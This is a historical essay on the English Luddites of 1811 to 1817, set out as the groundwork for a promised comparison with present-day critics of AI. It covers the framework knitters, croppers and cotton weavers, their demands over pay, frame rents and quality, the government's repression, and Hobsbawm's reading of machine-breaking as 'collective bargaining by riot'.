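# What the Luddites Wanted, and Whether Today's AI Critics Resemble Them

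## Who the Luddites were and what happened between 1811 and 1817

The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and North of England who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, in disputes with their employers over pay, skill, the quality of goods and who could enter their trades. They acted in the name of Ned Ludd, a fictional leader. Today "Luddite" means someone who fears new technology, and people apply it to critics of artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes as an insult or a badge of pride. Whether the word suits these critics depends on what the first Luddites did and wanted, which varied greatly by region. The historian Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, describes Luddism as an amalgam of local protests that shared a name.

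### The three trades

The first Luddites were framework knitters, also called stockingers, in Nottinghamshire and the nearby parts of Derbyshire and Leicestershire. They made stockings and lace on the stocking frame, a hand-powered knitting machine that was already about two hundred years old, so they had worked with machinery all their lives. Merchants called hosiers ran the trade through a system known as "putting out." They supplied yarn to knitters, who worked at home or in small workshops, and paid them by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the weekly rent even if they had produced nothing.

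About two-thirds of the knitters worked in the coarser branches of the trade. They averaged around seven shillings a week (a pound had twenty) when a large loaf cost more than one shilling, according to Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*. A knitter of finer goods could earn nearly three times as much in good times. The disputed frames were mostly "wide frames", which hosiers had begun using to make flat fabric for "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut out and sewn together instead of knitted in one piece.

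In the West Riding of Yorkshire the Luddites were mainly croppers, who finished woolen cloth. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes how they sheared the cloth's raised surface, or nap, with handheld shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. Croppers worked in the shops of master dressers, had a scarce skill and were better paid than most knitters. Randall ranks their union among the most powerful provincial craft unions of the period. Two machines threatened the croppers: the gig mill, which raised the nap, and the shearing frame, which cut it and took far less skill to use than hand shears.

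The unrest in Lancashire and Cheshire centered on cotton workers, most of them weavers who worked handlooms at home for piece rates. The weavers feared the steam-powered loom, which by 1811 could weave coarse calico at a profit. Larger manufacturers were starting to fill factories with these looms. The location of the machines determined much of what followed. The knitters' frames were scattered through villages, often in the knitter's own house, while power looms stood behind factory walls.

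### The pressures of 1811

Britain had been at war with France for most of two decades. In 1807 the government issued the first of the Orders in Council, decrees that blockaded the continental ports under Napoleon's control. The policy antagonized the United States, which closed its ports to British ships in 1809. Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool had both come to rely on American customers. A speculative boom then collapsed, and by April 1812, Randall reports, Yorkshire merchants had more than £1,000,000 worth of unsold cloth in their warehouses. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were both poor, so food prices rose as work became scarcer.

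Robert Baker, a London magistrate whom the government had sent to Nottingham, described to the Home Office how a slump of this kind led to a dispute over prices. In a letter of February 1812, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, he wrote that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been idle before the trouble began, and that some hosiers took advantage of this to give out work at reduced prices. Hosiers who still paid the full price were then undersold in London. New arrangements followed across the trade, which "soured the whole body of workmen" just as corn became scarce.

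Workers had few lawful remedies. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for them to join together to raise wages, although trade societies survived in practice, some under cover of mutual insurance clubs. Woolen workers had also relied on old statutes, some from Tudor times, that required apprenticeship in their trades and prohibited the gig mill. They petitioned Parliament to enforce these laws, while manufacturers petitioned for repeal, and Parliament repealed them in 1809. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, calls the repeal a pivotal moment because it showed woolen workers that the state would no longer hold employers to the old rules. Parliament had also refused to help cotton weavers a year earlier, when it rejected a minimum wage bill. The weavers went on strike, and soldiers shot two of them dead at a mass meeting in Manchester. The strike won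 a 20% raise, but it did not last.

### From Arnold to Loughborough

The protests began mildly in February 1811, when knitters entered workshops in Arnold, a village north of Nottingham, and removed the jack-wires, small parts without which a frame could not run. Griffin relates that they left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behavior. On March 11 a large crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham's marketplace to complain about their conditions. Magistrates dispersed them, and that night a crowd at Arnold smashed the frames of unpopular hosiers. Randall puts the number of frames at fifty, Griffin at sixty and Gedling Borough Council's *The Luddites* at sixty-three. Attacks in other villages followed until March 26, when a meeting of hosiers condemned the violence and recommended a return to the old prices, and the summer that followed was quiet.

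The agreement failed in the autumn, as trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames. On the night of November 10 a party of men attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. The defenders shot dead one of the attackers, John Westby. Roberts has traced him in the parish registers and found that he was a young widower with two small children. The other attackers regrouped, forced their way in and destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, but left the ordinary frames standing.

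Over the next three months, small disguised parties attacked across the county, sometimes in several villages on one night. Roberts counts 151 reported incidents in the two main periods of Midland Luddism, March to April 1811 and October 1811 to February 1812. Only 27 were outside Nottinghamshire. By the usual estimate, the Luddites broke about a thousand frames.

Ned Ludd became famous during these months, as hosiers began to receive threatening letters signed with his name and newspapers spread it. In Randall's retelling, Ned was a knitter's apprentice who made his stockings too loosely. His critics told him to "square his needles", a trade term for adjusting the frame, but he took the order literally and flattened the works with a hammer. Other versions place the event near Leicester in 1779. The story goes back to a Nottingham newspaper of December 1811, when the attacks were already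 well under way, and nobody has found independent evidence that Ludd existed.

The name was useful as a signature, though, because anyone could sign as General Ludd. The authorities kept looking for a commander, but there was no actual general to arrest. When a clothier in distant Gloucestershire received a threat from "E. Lud" in May 1812, the writer turned out to be a fifteen-year-old employee. Navickas, in *The search for 'General Ludd'*, therefore studies the general as a mythology and a shared identity.

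Machine-breaking reached Yorkshire on February 22, 1812, when about a hundred men with blackened faces smashed shearing frames at Marsh, near Huddersfield, and at nearby Crosland Moor. Afterwards their leader called the roll, and each man answered to a number instead of his name. Within six weeks most of the small master dressers who had bought shearing frames had either dismantled them or lost them to the hammer. That left the large mills. On April 9 some three hundred men wrecked one at Horbury, near Wakefield, and two or three nights later a large force marched on Rawfolds Mill, which belonged to William Cartwright. (The indictment in Luddite Bicentenary's *The trial of the men accused of attacking Rawfolds Mill* (2013) has April 11; Randall has the 12th.)

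Cartwright had expected them, so he had built a breastwork of flagstones behind the windows and kept soldiers in the mill every night. The attackers struck the doors with sledgehammers and axes under heavy fire, but failed to get in and left two dying men behind.

The defeat exposed the weakness of the croppers' position. They could frighten a small master into giving up his machines, but as long as the fortified mills kept theirs, competition would force him to buy machines again or close. Some croppers turned to murder. On April 18 gunmen shot at Cartwright and missed. Later that month others killed William Horsfall, a mill owner at Marsden, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. After that, raids on houses for guns largely replaced attacks on machines.

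Events in Lancashire and Cheshire were harder to classify because attacks on looms overlapped with food riots and radical politics. At Stockport in April, crowds broke the windows of several power-loom factories in daylight and destroyed the looms in one. Over the following days, two men in women's clothes, who called themselves "General Ludd's wives", led parties through the district demanding food and money. At Middleton on April 20, the defenders of Daniel Burton's mill fatally wounded five of the crowd. Randall notes that only two of the people soldiers killed in the fighting that followed were cotton workers. The others included miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier, which suggests that support extended well beyond the trade. On April 24, rioters burned down a factory at Westhoughton containing about 170 steam looms.

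By the end of April 1812 machine-breaking had largely stopped in all three regions. It returned to the Midlands in 1814 and again in 1816, when a band led by James Towle, a knitter who had been active from the beginning, attacked Heathcoat and Boden's lace factory at Loughborough and tried to kill a workman guarding it. Seven men were eventually hanged for the raid. Binfield dates the end of the period to April 1817.

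### The state's response

A secret committee of Nottingham officials and hosiers raised about £2,000 to reward informers. Ludd's reply of December 23, 1811, which survives in the Home Office papers and in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, threatened death to anyone who informed the "Silley Committee" about frame-breaking. Hardly anyone informed, partly from fear and partly because much of the population supported the Luddites.

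The authorities relied on soldiers from the start. Magistrates called out troops against a crowd in Nottingham on March 11, 1811, and more arrived in November. The Home Secretary told Parliament that the 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry in Nottingham were the largest force ever needed against a local disturbance. By May 1812 there were perhaps 35,000 troops across the disturbed counties, including militia, according to an estimate that Randall repeats. Magistrates and generals also used spies, whose reports were often contradictory. Some magistrates interrogated suspects so roughly that Randall thinks they probably used torture.

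In February 1812 the government asked Parliament to make frame-breaking punishable by death. The existing penalty, under an act of 1788, was up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Lord Liverpool spoke for the government in the House of Lords on February 27, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He conceded that the main difficulty was catching anyone, but argued that the terror of hanging would work where lesser punishments had not, and that the measure was only temporary.

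The poet Lord Byron answered him in his first speech to the House. Byron had recently been in Nottinghamshire, and he said that only "absolute want" could have driven a once industrious people to take such risks. He argued that the new frames put men out of work to make inferior goods for export. This might not have hurt the workers in prosperous times, he said, but the goods were now rotting in warehouses, which he blamed mainly on the government's war policy. He also thought the bill would defeat its own purpose, because people who refused to inform on their neighbors when the penalty was transportation were unlikely to do so when it was death. He said the Crown would need "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" to convict a starving man under such a law.

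Byron had a point about the witnesses. Three days earlier, the town clerk of Nottingham, who opposed the Luddites, had warned the Home Secretary that his own informants would stop informing if their evidence could get someone hanged. The bill still became law on March 20, 1812. No court seems to have hanged anyone under it. When it expired, Parliament made the penalty transportation for life, then restored the death penalty in 1817. The 1812 act may still have had some deterrent effect. Randall believes that, together with the extra troops, it changed the mood of the Midlands, but attacks there were already declining when it passed.

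The hangings that broke Yorkshire Luddism rested on other laws. A special court opened at York in January 1813, and on January 8 the authorities hanged George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith for the murder of Horsfall. Four days later the judge, Baron Thomson, sentenced fifteen more men to death, five for the assault on Rawfolds and ten for robberies, many of them committed in the search for arms. Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013) contains his speech, in which he told the prisoners that they had acted on "a strange delusion" that machinery harmed the workers whose labor it replaced. The Lord Chancellor and Lord Lauderdale had taken the same view in the Lords, though Lauderdale blamed government policy for much of the distress. One of the fifteen received a pardon on condition of transportation for life, and the other fourteen were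 hanged, bringing the total at York to seventeen. Six men were transported for seven years for their part in administering an illegal oath.

Repression was probably not the only thing that ended the movement. The government withdrew the Orders in Council in June 1812, and trade began to recover. Binfield also cites a fall in food prices and some concessions from employers, and takes the timing as evidence that machinery alone was not the main cause of the anger.

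### Four questions for comparison

Breaking a machine is weak evidence of what a man thought of machines. The men at Bulwell spared the ordinary frames, while the crowds in Lancashire wanted the power looms gone. Four questions are more useful for understanding a person's views, and they can be asked of a stockinger of 1811 or a critic of AI.

1. **What did the group stand to lose?** A cropper could lose his entire trade to the shearing frame. A knitter was more likely to keep his work and see its price and reputation fall.
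2. **What did it ask for?** Demands are better evidence than slogans, and the Luddites put a good many of theirs in writing.
3. **Would it accept the technology on some terms?** Someone who would accept a machine under different ownership, pay or rules has a dispute with the people who control it. Technophobia, in the strict sense, is hostility to the machine on any terms.
4. **What power did it have to get its way?** This might be a skill that employers could not replace, a union, friends in Parliament or the sympathy of neighbors. For the croppers after 1809 it was mostly the threat of damage, and at Rawfolds the threat failed.

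## What the knitters, croppers and weavers asked for

The framework knitters left the clearest record of their demands, beginning in February 1811, when they took jack-wires from workshops in Arnold. Griffin lists their conditions for returning the wires: hosiers were to pay fair prices, employ only men who had served an apprenticeship, stop making cut-ups on the larger frames, and pay in money instead of goods. The knitters also objected to the weekly rent on their frames. According to Binfield's *Luddites and Luddism* (2004), they negotiated with the hosiers in public in December 1811, partly through the Nottingham newspapers, but failed to get piece rates and frame rents restored to their earlier levels.

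Many of the writings attributed to the Luddites are anonymous threats that anyone could have written, but their opponents described the same aims. On December 18, 1811, the Prince Regent offered £50 for each conviction. His proclamation, published in The Gazette as *A Proclamation*, accused the stockingers of using force to make employers accept "certain Regulations prescribed by themselves" about work and wages, but did not accuse them of opposing machinery.

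### Prices, rents and payment in goods

The knitters had wanted better pay for at least a generation. In 1778 they petitioned Parliament for a law to regulate their wages and stop hosiers and their agents from underpaying them, according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*. In 1811 the knitters mostly wanted a return to rates that hosiers had recently paid, and a meeting of hosiers that March had recommended the same thing.

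Frame rent was harder to settle because nobody could say what a fair rent was. The hosier deducted it from the knitter's earnings each week. A speaker in Parliament in 1853 quoted a government commissioner's finding that the amount followed "no fixed rule or principle whatever" and did not depend on the frame's value or the knitter's earnings from it (Hansard's *Payment of Wages Bill*). The speech came forty years after the Luddites, but the knitters' leaders had made a similar complaint at the time. Gravener Henson, a Nottingham lace worker who led their campaign in Parliament, told a select committee in May 1812 that rents should be a fixed percentage of the frame's value (Luddite Bicentenary's *20th May 1812* (2012) summarizes his evidence).

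Thomas Large, a silk knitter on Henson's committee, went further. In evidence summarized in Luddite Bicentenary's *13th May 1812* (2012), he asked Parliament to limit the number of frames for rent as well as the rent itself, and he accepted that fewer people would then have work in the trade. His request makes sense given how the rents worked. A hosier who let ten frames at a shilling each collected ten shillings a week whether the knitters were fully employed or half idle. When orders were short, he had a reason to spread them over many frames, and each knitter paid a full rent out of part of a week's earnings.

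Payment in goods, known as truck, let masters cut wages without changing the price list. Edward Allen, another witness, said that it was particularly common in Sutton-in-Ashfield, where masters overvalued the goods they gave out. He denied that they paid in goods because coins were short, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *16th May 1812* (2012). It is unclear how widespread truck was. One member of Parliament had told the Commons in February that only the "lower classes" of masters used it, and that he had never meant to accuse the wealthier manufacturers (Hansard's *HC Deb 25 February 1812 vol 21 c962*). Both men may have been right, since truck could have been common in a particular village even if only small masters used it.

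### A knitter's week

An example shows how all this affected a household. British History Online's *The City of Leicester* reports that hosiers there paid 7s 6d (seven shillings and sixpence, with twelve pence to the shilling) for a dozen of one type of stocking in 1815, and 4s 6d in 1841. Both rates are from after 1811. For illustration, suppose that a knitter makes two dozen a week, pays a shilling in frame rent, and spends ninepence a dozen on needles, candles and other costs.

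| | Old rate | Reduced rate | Reduced rate, half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per dozen | 7s 6d | 4s 6d | 4s 6d |
| Dozens made | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gross pay | 15s | 9s | 4s 6d |
| Frame rent | 1s | 1s | 1s |
| Other costs | 1s 6d | 1s 6d | 9d |
| **Net pay** | **12s 6d** | **6s 6d** | **2s 9d** |

The price falls by 40% but the knitter's net pay falls by 48%, because his rent and other costs stay the same. To earn 12s 6d again at the new price, he would need to make 3.6 dozen a week instead of two, and if every knitter tried this, the hosiers would have even more unsold stockings. In the last column, rent alone takes more than a fifth of his gross pay. If the hosier paid the 6s 6d in truck, meaning in goods, and marked them up by a fifth, the knitter would receive what he could have bought elsewhere for 5s 5d.

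For comparison, Large said he earned between half a guinea (10s 6d) and 15 shillings a week at plain silk work, one of the better branches.

### Colts, cut-ups and the name of the trade

The demand to exclude colts rested on an Elizabethan statute that required a seven-year apprenticeship. Allen told the committee that colts now made up two-thirds of the trade's workers in the Midlands. He had a stake in the matter and may have exaggerated. If he was even roughly right, the rule had broken down long before, and enforcing it strictly would have shut out most of the people then knitting.

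Knitters objected to colts because colts increased the supply of labor and would work for less. A master who took on too many apprentices could have the same effect. William Felkin, a nineteenth-century historian of the trade, told of a London master named Fellows who promised his workmen in about 1710 that he would keep to the rules, then moved his frames to Nottingham and broke his promise. He was said to have had 49 apprentices at one time. Parishes had placed many of them with him, paying him at least £5 each, to judge from History of Information's *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames*. So a master could collect a fee for taking on a worker who then competed with grown men. John Russell's *The Luddites*, a paper for the Thoroton Society, a Nottinghamshire history society, quotes a contemporary statement that, a century later, Luddites at Kimberley,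 near Nottingham, destroyed some frames because they believed the man who held them had been teaching people to knit without binding them as apprentices.

The writer of that statement also noted that "the wide frames used for cut-ups were the most obnoxious." A wide frame worked like an ordinary stocking frame but had more needles in a row, so it produced a broader piece of fabric. On the ordinary frame, a skilled knitter shaped the stocking as he made it, a step that cut-ups eliminated. Knitters had been protesting against wide frames since their introduction in 1776. By 1811 hosiers had begun to use more of them, and Griffin notes that hosiers could hire women to work the frames at lower wages.

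Cut-ups left less work for the knitters, because one worker could make the fabric for several stockings in the time it took to shape one properly. Cut-ups also wore badly, and Binfield describes them as flimsy and likely to lose their shape. According to Hansard, Byron told the Lords that the trade called such goods "Spider work". A customer whose stockings fell apart might blame Nottingham stockings in general. The hosier would then keep his profit, but every knitter in the district would lose some business. The knitters therefore cared about quality partly because it affected their pay, although they also seem to have taken pride in the work.

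The lace workers made the same complaint about "single-press" lace. Large explained that makers looped it once instead of twice, so it lost its shape in the wash. He said manufacturers had broken agreements not to produce it and had sold it as the best kind at a large profit. By his account, the trade had 1,200 frames at work in 1807 and only 150 in 1812. He blamed the decline on this fraud, but also on the Orders in Council and the American trade restrictions, which he thought had led hosiers to adopt the new practices. His figures don't show how much damage bad lace did on its own.

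The same grievance appears in a letter that Russell transcribes, dated February 16 from "Robin Hoods Cave". The writer, who signed as "Joe Firebrand", accused three men of opposing "the publick good" by making single-press lace and another cheap fabric. He gave them fourteen days to finish the work already on their frames. He threatened to burn down their houses if they continued after that, and included the recipe for the fire. His demand was quite narrow, since the men could keep their frames and their business as long as they made better lace.

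### The Charter of 1663

The knitters claimed that the law was already on their side, citing the charter of the Worshipful Company of Framework Knitters, a London guild. Oliver Cromwell had granted the guild's first charter in 1657, which covered silk knitting in the City of London and for four miles around it. Charles II replaced this with a much broader charter on August 19, 1663 (the Company's *Company Heritage*). The new charter applied to the whole of England and Wales, and the Company set up subsidiary courts at Nottingham and Leicester (AIM25's *Worshipful Company of Framework Knitters*).

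The powers it granted closely matched the grievances of 1811. Knitting Together's *The Worshipful Company of Framework Knitters* explains that the Company could control apprenticeship, inspect the quality of goods and stop the export of frames, and that the king instructed mayors, bailiffs and constables across the country to help its officers. Binfield adds that the officers had rights of search and could prosecute people who sold substandard goods or undercut prices. A royal document therefore seemed to authorise action against the colts, cut-ups and price-cutters that knitters wanted to get rid of.

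By 1811 the charter was obscure and perhaps largely disused, but it still had some legal force. In 1808 the Company had sued William Payne for setting up in business without being a freeman of the trade, and the Court of King's Bench ruled in its favor. Appealing to the charter was therefore more realistic than it may sound, although the knitters could not make the Company's officers act in every village in Nottinghamshire.

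Luddites claimed this authority for themselves in two declarations. The earlier one, headed "Declaration; Extraordinary" and dated November 1811, is in effect a court judgment against Charles Lacy, a Nottingham lace manufacturer. Luddite Bicentenary's *November 1811* (2011) gives the full text. The declaration opens with the legal formula "Whereas, it hath been represented to us", as the Prince Regent's proclamation did a few weeks later. The writers charged Lacy with making £15,000 from fraudulent cotton net and reducing seven hundred workmen to poverty. They found that he had acted from greed, declared the money forfeit, and ordered him to divide it equally within ten days among the men who had made cotton net in 1807. If he failed to do so, "Edward Ludd" was to have him put to death and could distribute £50 to those who carried out the sentence.

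The sum works out at about £21 for each of the seven hundred, or more than half a year's earnings at Large's rates. Like Large, the writers treated 1807 as the last good year. They condemned Lacy for making net out of a single thread, but did not mention the new lace machine that he and his business partner, John Heathcoat, had patented in 1809. If the writers had objected chiefly to new machinery, the patent would have been an obvious thing to hold against him.

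The second declaration, issued in the name of the framework knitters on January 1, 1812, was more political. Binfield thinks it parodied the Prince Regent's proclamation, offering its own reward in answer to the official one. Its writer believed that the charter of "our late Sovereign Lord Charles the Second" let the knitters disregard the act of Parliament that made frame-breaking a felony. No lawyer would have accepted this, because the powers Binfield describes allowed the Company to search and prosecute, but did not allow individual knitters to overrule Parliament. Still, Binfield argues persuasively that the borrowed language was more than mockery. The Midlands Luddites wanted the authorities to recognize rules that an earlier government had approved. Even in their song "General Ludd's Triumph," a "unanimous vote of the Trade" passes sentence.

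### Henson's bill

While the declarations circulated, other knitters sought a new law through Parliament. Henson had been an apprentice on the stocking frame before he moved into lace, and had led a failed strike in 1810. In 1811 he tried and failed to prosecute four hosiers under the Combination Acts, which in theory also prohibited employers from joining together. In 1812 he went to London for the United Committee of Framework Knitters to press for a bill. Some contemporaries suspected him of being Ned Ludd, but he later said that Luddites had threatened his life for opposing their methods, and historians disagree about how close he was to them. His bill is good evidence of what organized knitters wanted and weaker evidence of what the machine-breakers wanted, though their grievances overlap heavily.

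The bill's stated purpose was to prevent "Frauds and Abuses" in the manufacture and in the payment of the people employed in it. A select committee of the Commons heard the workers' witnesses in May. John Blackner, who had been a knitter for 32 years, told it that the trade had flourished under the old protective laws and that "innovations" had damaged it. Luddite Bicentenary's *15th May 1812* (2012) points out that "innovations" also covered shoddy working practices, so he did not necessarily mean new machines.

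The committee then heard the hosiers and changed its mind about several clauses. Its second report, summarized in Luddite Bicentenary's *16th July 1812* (2012), confirmed that workmen suffered "deductions in various ways" from their pay. But the members doubted that legislation could cure this, and thought that trade should as far as possible "find its own level". They recommended dropping certain clauses on hosiery but keeping regulations for lace, which they hoped would guarantee a more durable product. The lace regulations were to be an experiment, expiring early in 1815 unless Parliament renewed them. Ordinary stocking knitters, the majority of the trade, would have gained little.

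The bill was before the Commons on July 21, according to Hansard, and the Lords rejected it three days later in a single afternoon. All four peers who spoke opposed it. Their speeches are in Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012). Lord Lauderdale objected to any interference in bargains between masters and workmen. He argued that if the law set a minimum wage, masters would dismiss men altogether when trade was slack. He also objected to banning a product that people at home and abroad wanted to buy, merely because someone thought it was not good enough. Parliament might as well ban worsted stockings, he said, and assume that everyone would then wear silk. Lord Liverpool, who had become prime minister in June, recommended "laisser faire" and said that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery. The bill, however, as the committee had described it, was about payment and quality.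 The Lords postponed it for three months, the customary way of killing a bill.

Lauderdale's point about employment was serious, but Large had already conceded much the same point when he asked for fewer frames. He preferred a smaller trade in which people could live on their earnings to a large one in which they could not. Parliament could reasonably have disagreed with him, but he had not misunderstood the economics. The comparison with silk is less convincing, because anyone can tell a worsted stocking from a silk one, whereas Large complained that buyers could not tell single-press lace from the better kind until they had washed it. The comparison works better against the ban on cut-ups, at least where customers knew what they were getting and wanted something cheap.

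### The croppers and the two machines

The croppers of Yorkshire made a simpler demand, that employers not use the machines. Woolen cloth came to them with an uneven surface. They raised the loose fibers into a nap by brushing the cloth with teasels, which are prickly plant heads, and then cut the nap level with heavy shears. Doing this evenly, without nicking the cloth, took years to learn, and a bad cropper could ruin a piece that many people had already worked on.

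The gig mill replaced the brushing by drawing the cloth over a turning cylinder set with teasels. The shearing frame replaced the cutting with shears mounted in a carriage, which moved across the cloth while the machine opened and closed the blades. Binfield writes that the machines could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth, so the croppers, like the knitters, could argue that the trade's reputation was at risk. But the far greater threat was to their jobs, because the two machines together did almost everything a cropper did.

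The croppers' legal case rested on a mid-sixteenth-century statute against the gig mill, passed under Edward VI. The statute was weak support even before its repeal in 1809. Griffin mentions an unsuccessful prosecution in 1795 against Samuel Cook, who had put up an "experimental" gig mill on the edge of Marlborough in Wiltshire. Cloth workers in the same county later tried to have gig mills and shearing frames treated as a legal nuisance, and also failed. No comparable law protected croppers from the shearing frame, which was the greater threat and the machine the Yorkshire Luddites mostly attacked.

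Binfield connects this lack of legal support with the more radical tone of the Yorkshire writings. In a leaflet of early 1812, "General Ludd Commander of the Army of Redressers" called on croppers, weavers and the public to take up arms and throw off the "hateful Yoke" of the king, his son and their ministers. The knitters, who had a charter to point to, seldom wrote like this. Binfield admits that it would be hard to prove the charter made the difference. Another possible explanation is that the knitters asked for terms some hosiers already observed, while the croppers wanted mill owners to give up an investment altogether. Parliament had recently removed the last legal obstacle to that investment, so the croppers had less reason to expect anything from the existing government.

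### The cotton weavers and the minimum wage

The cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire had asked for a legal minimum wage for several years before anyone there acted in Ludd's name. Because they were paid by the piece, this meant a minimum price for weaving a given length of cloth. A manufacturer who cut his rates could undersell the others, who then had to cut theirs. A legal minimum would have applied to every manufacturer, so those who wanted to pay a decent rate could have done so without losing customers. One of the weavers' petitions supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures, according to Griffin, who dismisses the select committee that looked into their grievances in 1808 as a "toothless sop".

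Both town and country weavers joined the strike of 1808, which followed the defeat of the minimum wage bill and lasted about two weeks. The authorities arrested thirty people at the mass meetings in Manchester. Some people sympathized with the weavers but rejected their methods. In one reply dated May 30, 1808, which The National Archives has transcribed, the writers promised to support the common good "in any constitutional manner" but advised the weavers to stop and return to their families and work. The strikers won a raise but lost it soon after trade stagnated in late 1810, because nothing obliged the manufacturers to keep paying it.

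The power loom was a separate problem. It used steam to make the movements that handloom weavers made with their hands and feet, so one person could produce more cloth with less training. The weavers were right about where the technology was heading, but in 1812 it had not yet replaced most of them. As late as 1827, a parliamentary committee described the change from hand loom to power loom as "still in gradual but certain progress", in the report reprinted as the Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* (2017). Most of the misery of 1812 must therefore have had other causes, above all low piece rates, bad trade and expensive food.

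The Lancashire demands are the hardest to identify because so many different people joined the disturbances. Binfield found documents that earlier historians had overlooked, showing that Luddites there also acted to defend the spinning trade. Griffin mentions threatening letters that cotton mill owners received for employing women. Lancashire had no equivalent of the knitters' charter or Henson's committee to combine these complaints into one program.

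### What an employer could have conceded

The trades differed most clearly in what an employer would have had to give up. A hosier could have met all the knitters' main demands and still run a business based on knitting machines. He would have had to pay more, hire apprenticed men and stop selling cut-ups. Without cut-ups, his wide frames might have been useful only for goods that needed the width. The owner of a shearing frame had no such option, because the croppers objected to what the machine was for. On the third question set out above, the knitters would accept the technology under certain rules, whereas the croppers, at least in 1812, wanted the shearing frame gone.

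The cotton weavers fall somewhere between the knitters and the croppers, and their two aims partly conflicted. A minimum wage would have helped them against manufacturers who cut the price of handwoven cloth. It would not have stopped manufacturers from installing power looms, and it might have given them another reason to do so by making hand weaving more expensive.

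## The case that machine-breaking was a way of bargaining

A hosier could have granted most of the knitters' demands and stayed in business, so they may have broken his frames to make him grant them. The historian Eric Hobsbawm made the classic case for this view in *The machine breakers* (1952). He argued that British workers had been wrecking their employers' property since the seventeenth century, usually for a definite purpose and often with some success, and he called the practice "collective bargaining by riot". He was responding to scholars who thought the Luddites had lashed out blindly at progress, one of whom had recently called their movement "pointless" and "frenzied".

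### Two kinds of machine-breaking

Hobsbawm distinguished two kinds of machine-breaking, apart from the damage done in food riots. In the first, workers break a machine because its owner has cut their pay or hired outsiders. They have no particular objection to the machine itself, and will destroy his wool or his barn instead if that hurts him more. In the second, workers attack a new machine because it threatens their work. He put the Luddites of the Midlands in the first group.

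Most of his evidence came from earlier disputes. In 1726 and 1727, weavers in the West of England broke into the houses of masters and strikebreakers, spoiled wool and cut the cloth in the looms. They won something close to a collective contract, which Parliament approved. At Melksham in Wiltshire in 1738, rioters began by cutting the chains (the lengthwise threads) in the looms of a Mr Coulthurst "on account of his lowering of the Prices". Miners in Northumberland burned pithead machinery in the 1740s and got a sizeable raise. In 1765 they smashed machines and set coal on fire, and won the freedom to choose a new employer when their yearly contracts ended.

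Griffin also cites a 1789 strike at Long Benton, near Newcastle, in which miners smashed the pumping engines at several collieries. The engines replaced no workers and made deep mining possible, so the miners had no reason to want them permanently gone.

Hobsbawm accepted that many workers opposed labor-saving machines, but he thought they were mainly defending their jobs and customary standard of living, and would resist anything that threatened either. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against more productive looms in 1675, against people who wore printed calico in 1719, and against immigrants working below the usual rate in 1736. In the 1760s they wrecked looms because masters had cut the rates. Between 1778 and 1780, rioters in Lancashire destroyed large spinning jennies, which only a factory could use, but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer.

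The two kinds of machine-breaking can look identical during an attack. To prevent another, an employer facing a pay dispute can restore the old rate and keep his machine, but if the workers fear the machine itself, he has to stop using it.

### Why knitters broke frames instead of striking

Hobsbawm quotes an 1814 letter in which the town clerk of Nottingham explained why knitters might prefer breaking knitting frames to striking. The letter is useful because the clerk had no wish to flatter them. The knitters were then on strike against the firm of J. and George Ray, which was vulnerable to a stoppage because most of its men owned their frames. But most firms rented frames to their knitters, and through the frames, the clerk wrote, "acquire entire control of their workmen". He thought destroying frames was perhaps the most effective weapon the knitters had against those firms.

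The rent system shows what he meant. A knitter who went on strike still owed rent on his frame, and the hosier could take it back and give it to someone who would accept the lower price. A broken frame earned no rent, and nobody could work it. In *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, Horn (2005) values the thousand or so frames that the Luddites destroyed in the main Midlands campaign at £6,000 to £10,000, or £6 to £10 each. At a shilling a week, a hosier would have needed between two and four years' rent to recover the value of one frame.

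Breaking frames was also easier to organize than a strike. A strike required all the knitters to hold out for weeks, but they worked alone or in small groups across dozens of villages, most had no strike fund, and some were always poor enough to accept reduced pay. A few men could stop a workshop's production in one night, and neighbors who might have worked through a strike then had no frame to work on. Roberts also makes this point, and calls Luddism a war against fellow knitters as much as against hosiers.

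The threat of damage alone could be enough to deter employers from cutting wages. In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked a leading colliery manager whether owners on the Tyne and Wear could reduce wages without risking the destruction of the mines, and he said he thought they could not.

Hobsbawm recognized that machine-breaking worked best when employers changed wages suddenly and workers needed to apply pressure for a short time. It was less useful when they had to keep up the pressure, for example to restrict who could enter a trade. This suggests that the knitters had a better chance of restoring the old prices than of keeping out colts, since a hosier could quietly hire a colt again once the danger had passed.

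### Demands, damage and broken agreements

In January 1811 the firm of J. J. and D. Pritt promised in a signed statement in the Nottinghamshire papers not to reduce its prices. Other hosiers were less careful to maintain theirs, and History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* traces the first protests, in February, to the breakdown of an agreement about wages.

That month the knitters removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups. This was the mildest form of pressure available, because a hosier could have his frame working again once he got the wires back. The knitters left the wires in churches, in effect offering to return them if the hosiers agreed to their conditions. According to Randall, the makers of cut-ups refused to compromise.

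The smashing began at Arnold on March 11. John Blackner, a former knitter who later gave evidence for Henson's bill, described it in his history of Nottingham as "vengeance upon some of the hosiers, for reducing the established prices". The Arnold Local History Group, on Gedling Borough Council's website, counts over a hundred more frames broken in the surrounding villages between March 16 and 23. On March 26 the hosiers recommended the old prices for "full-fashioned" work, meaning stockings shaped on the frame. They had conceded the main point about pay, but they did not ban cut-ups, and no hosier had to follow the recommendation.

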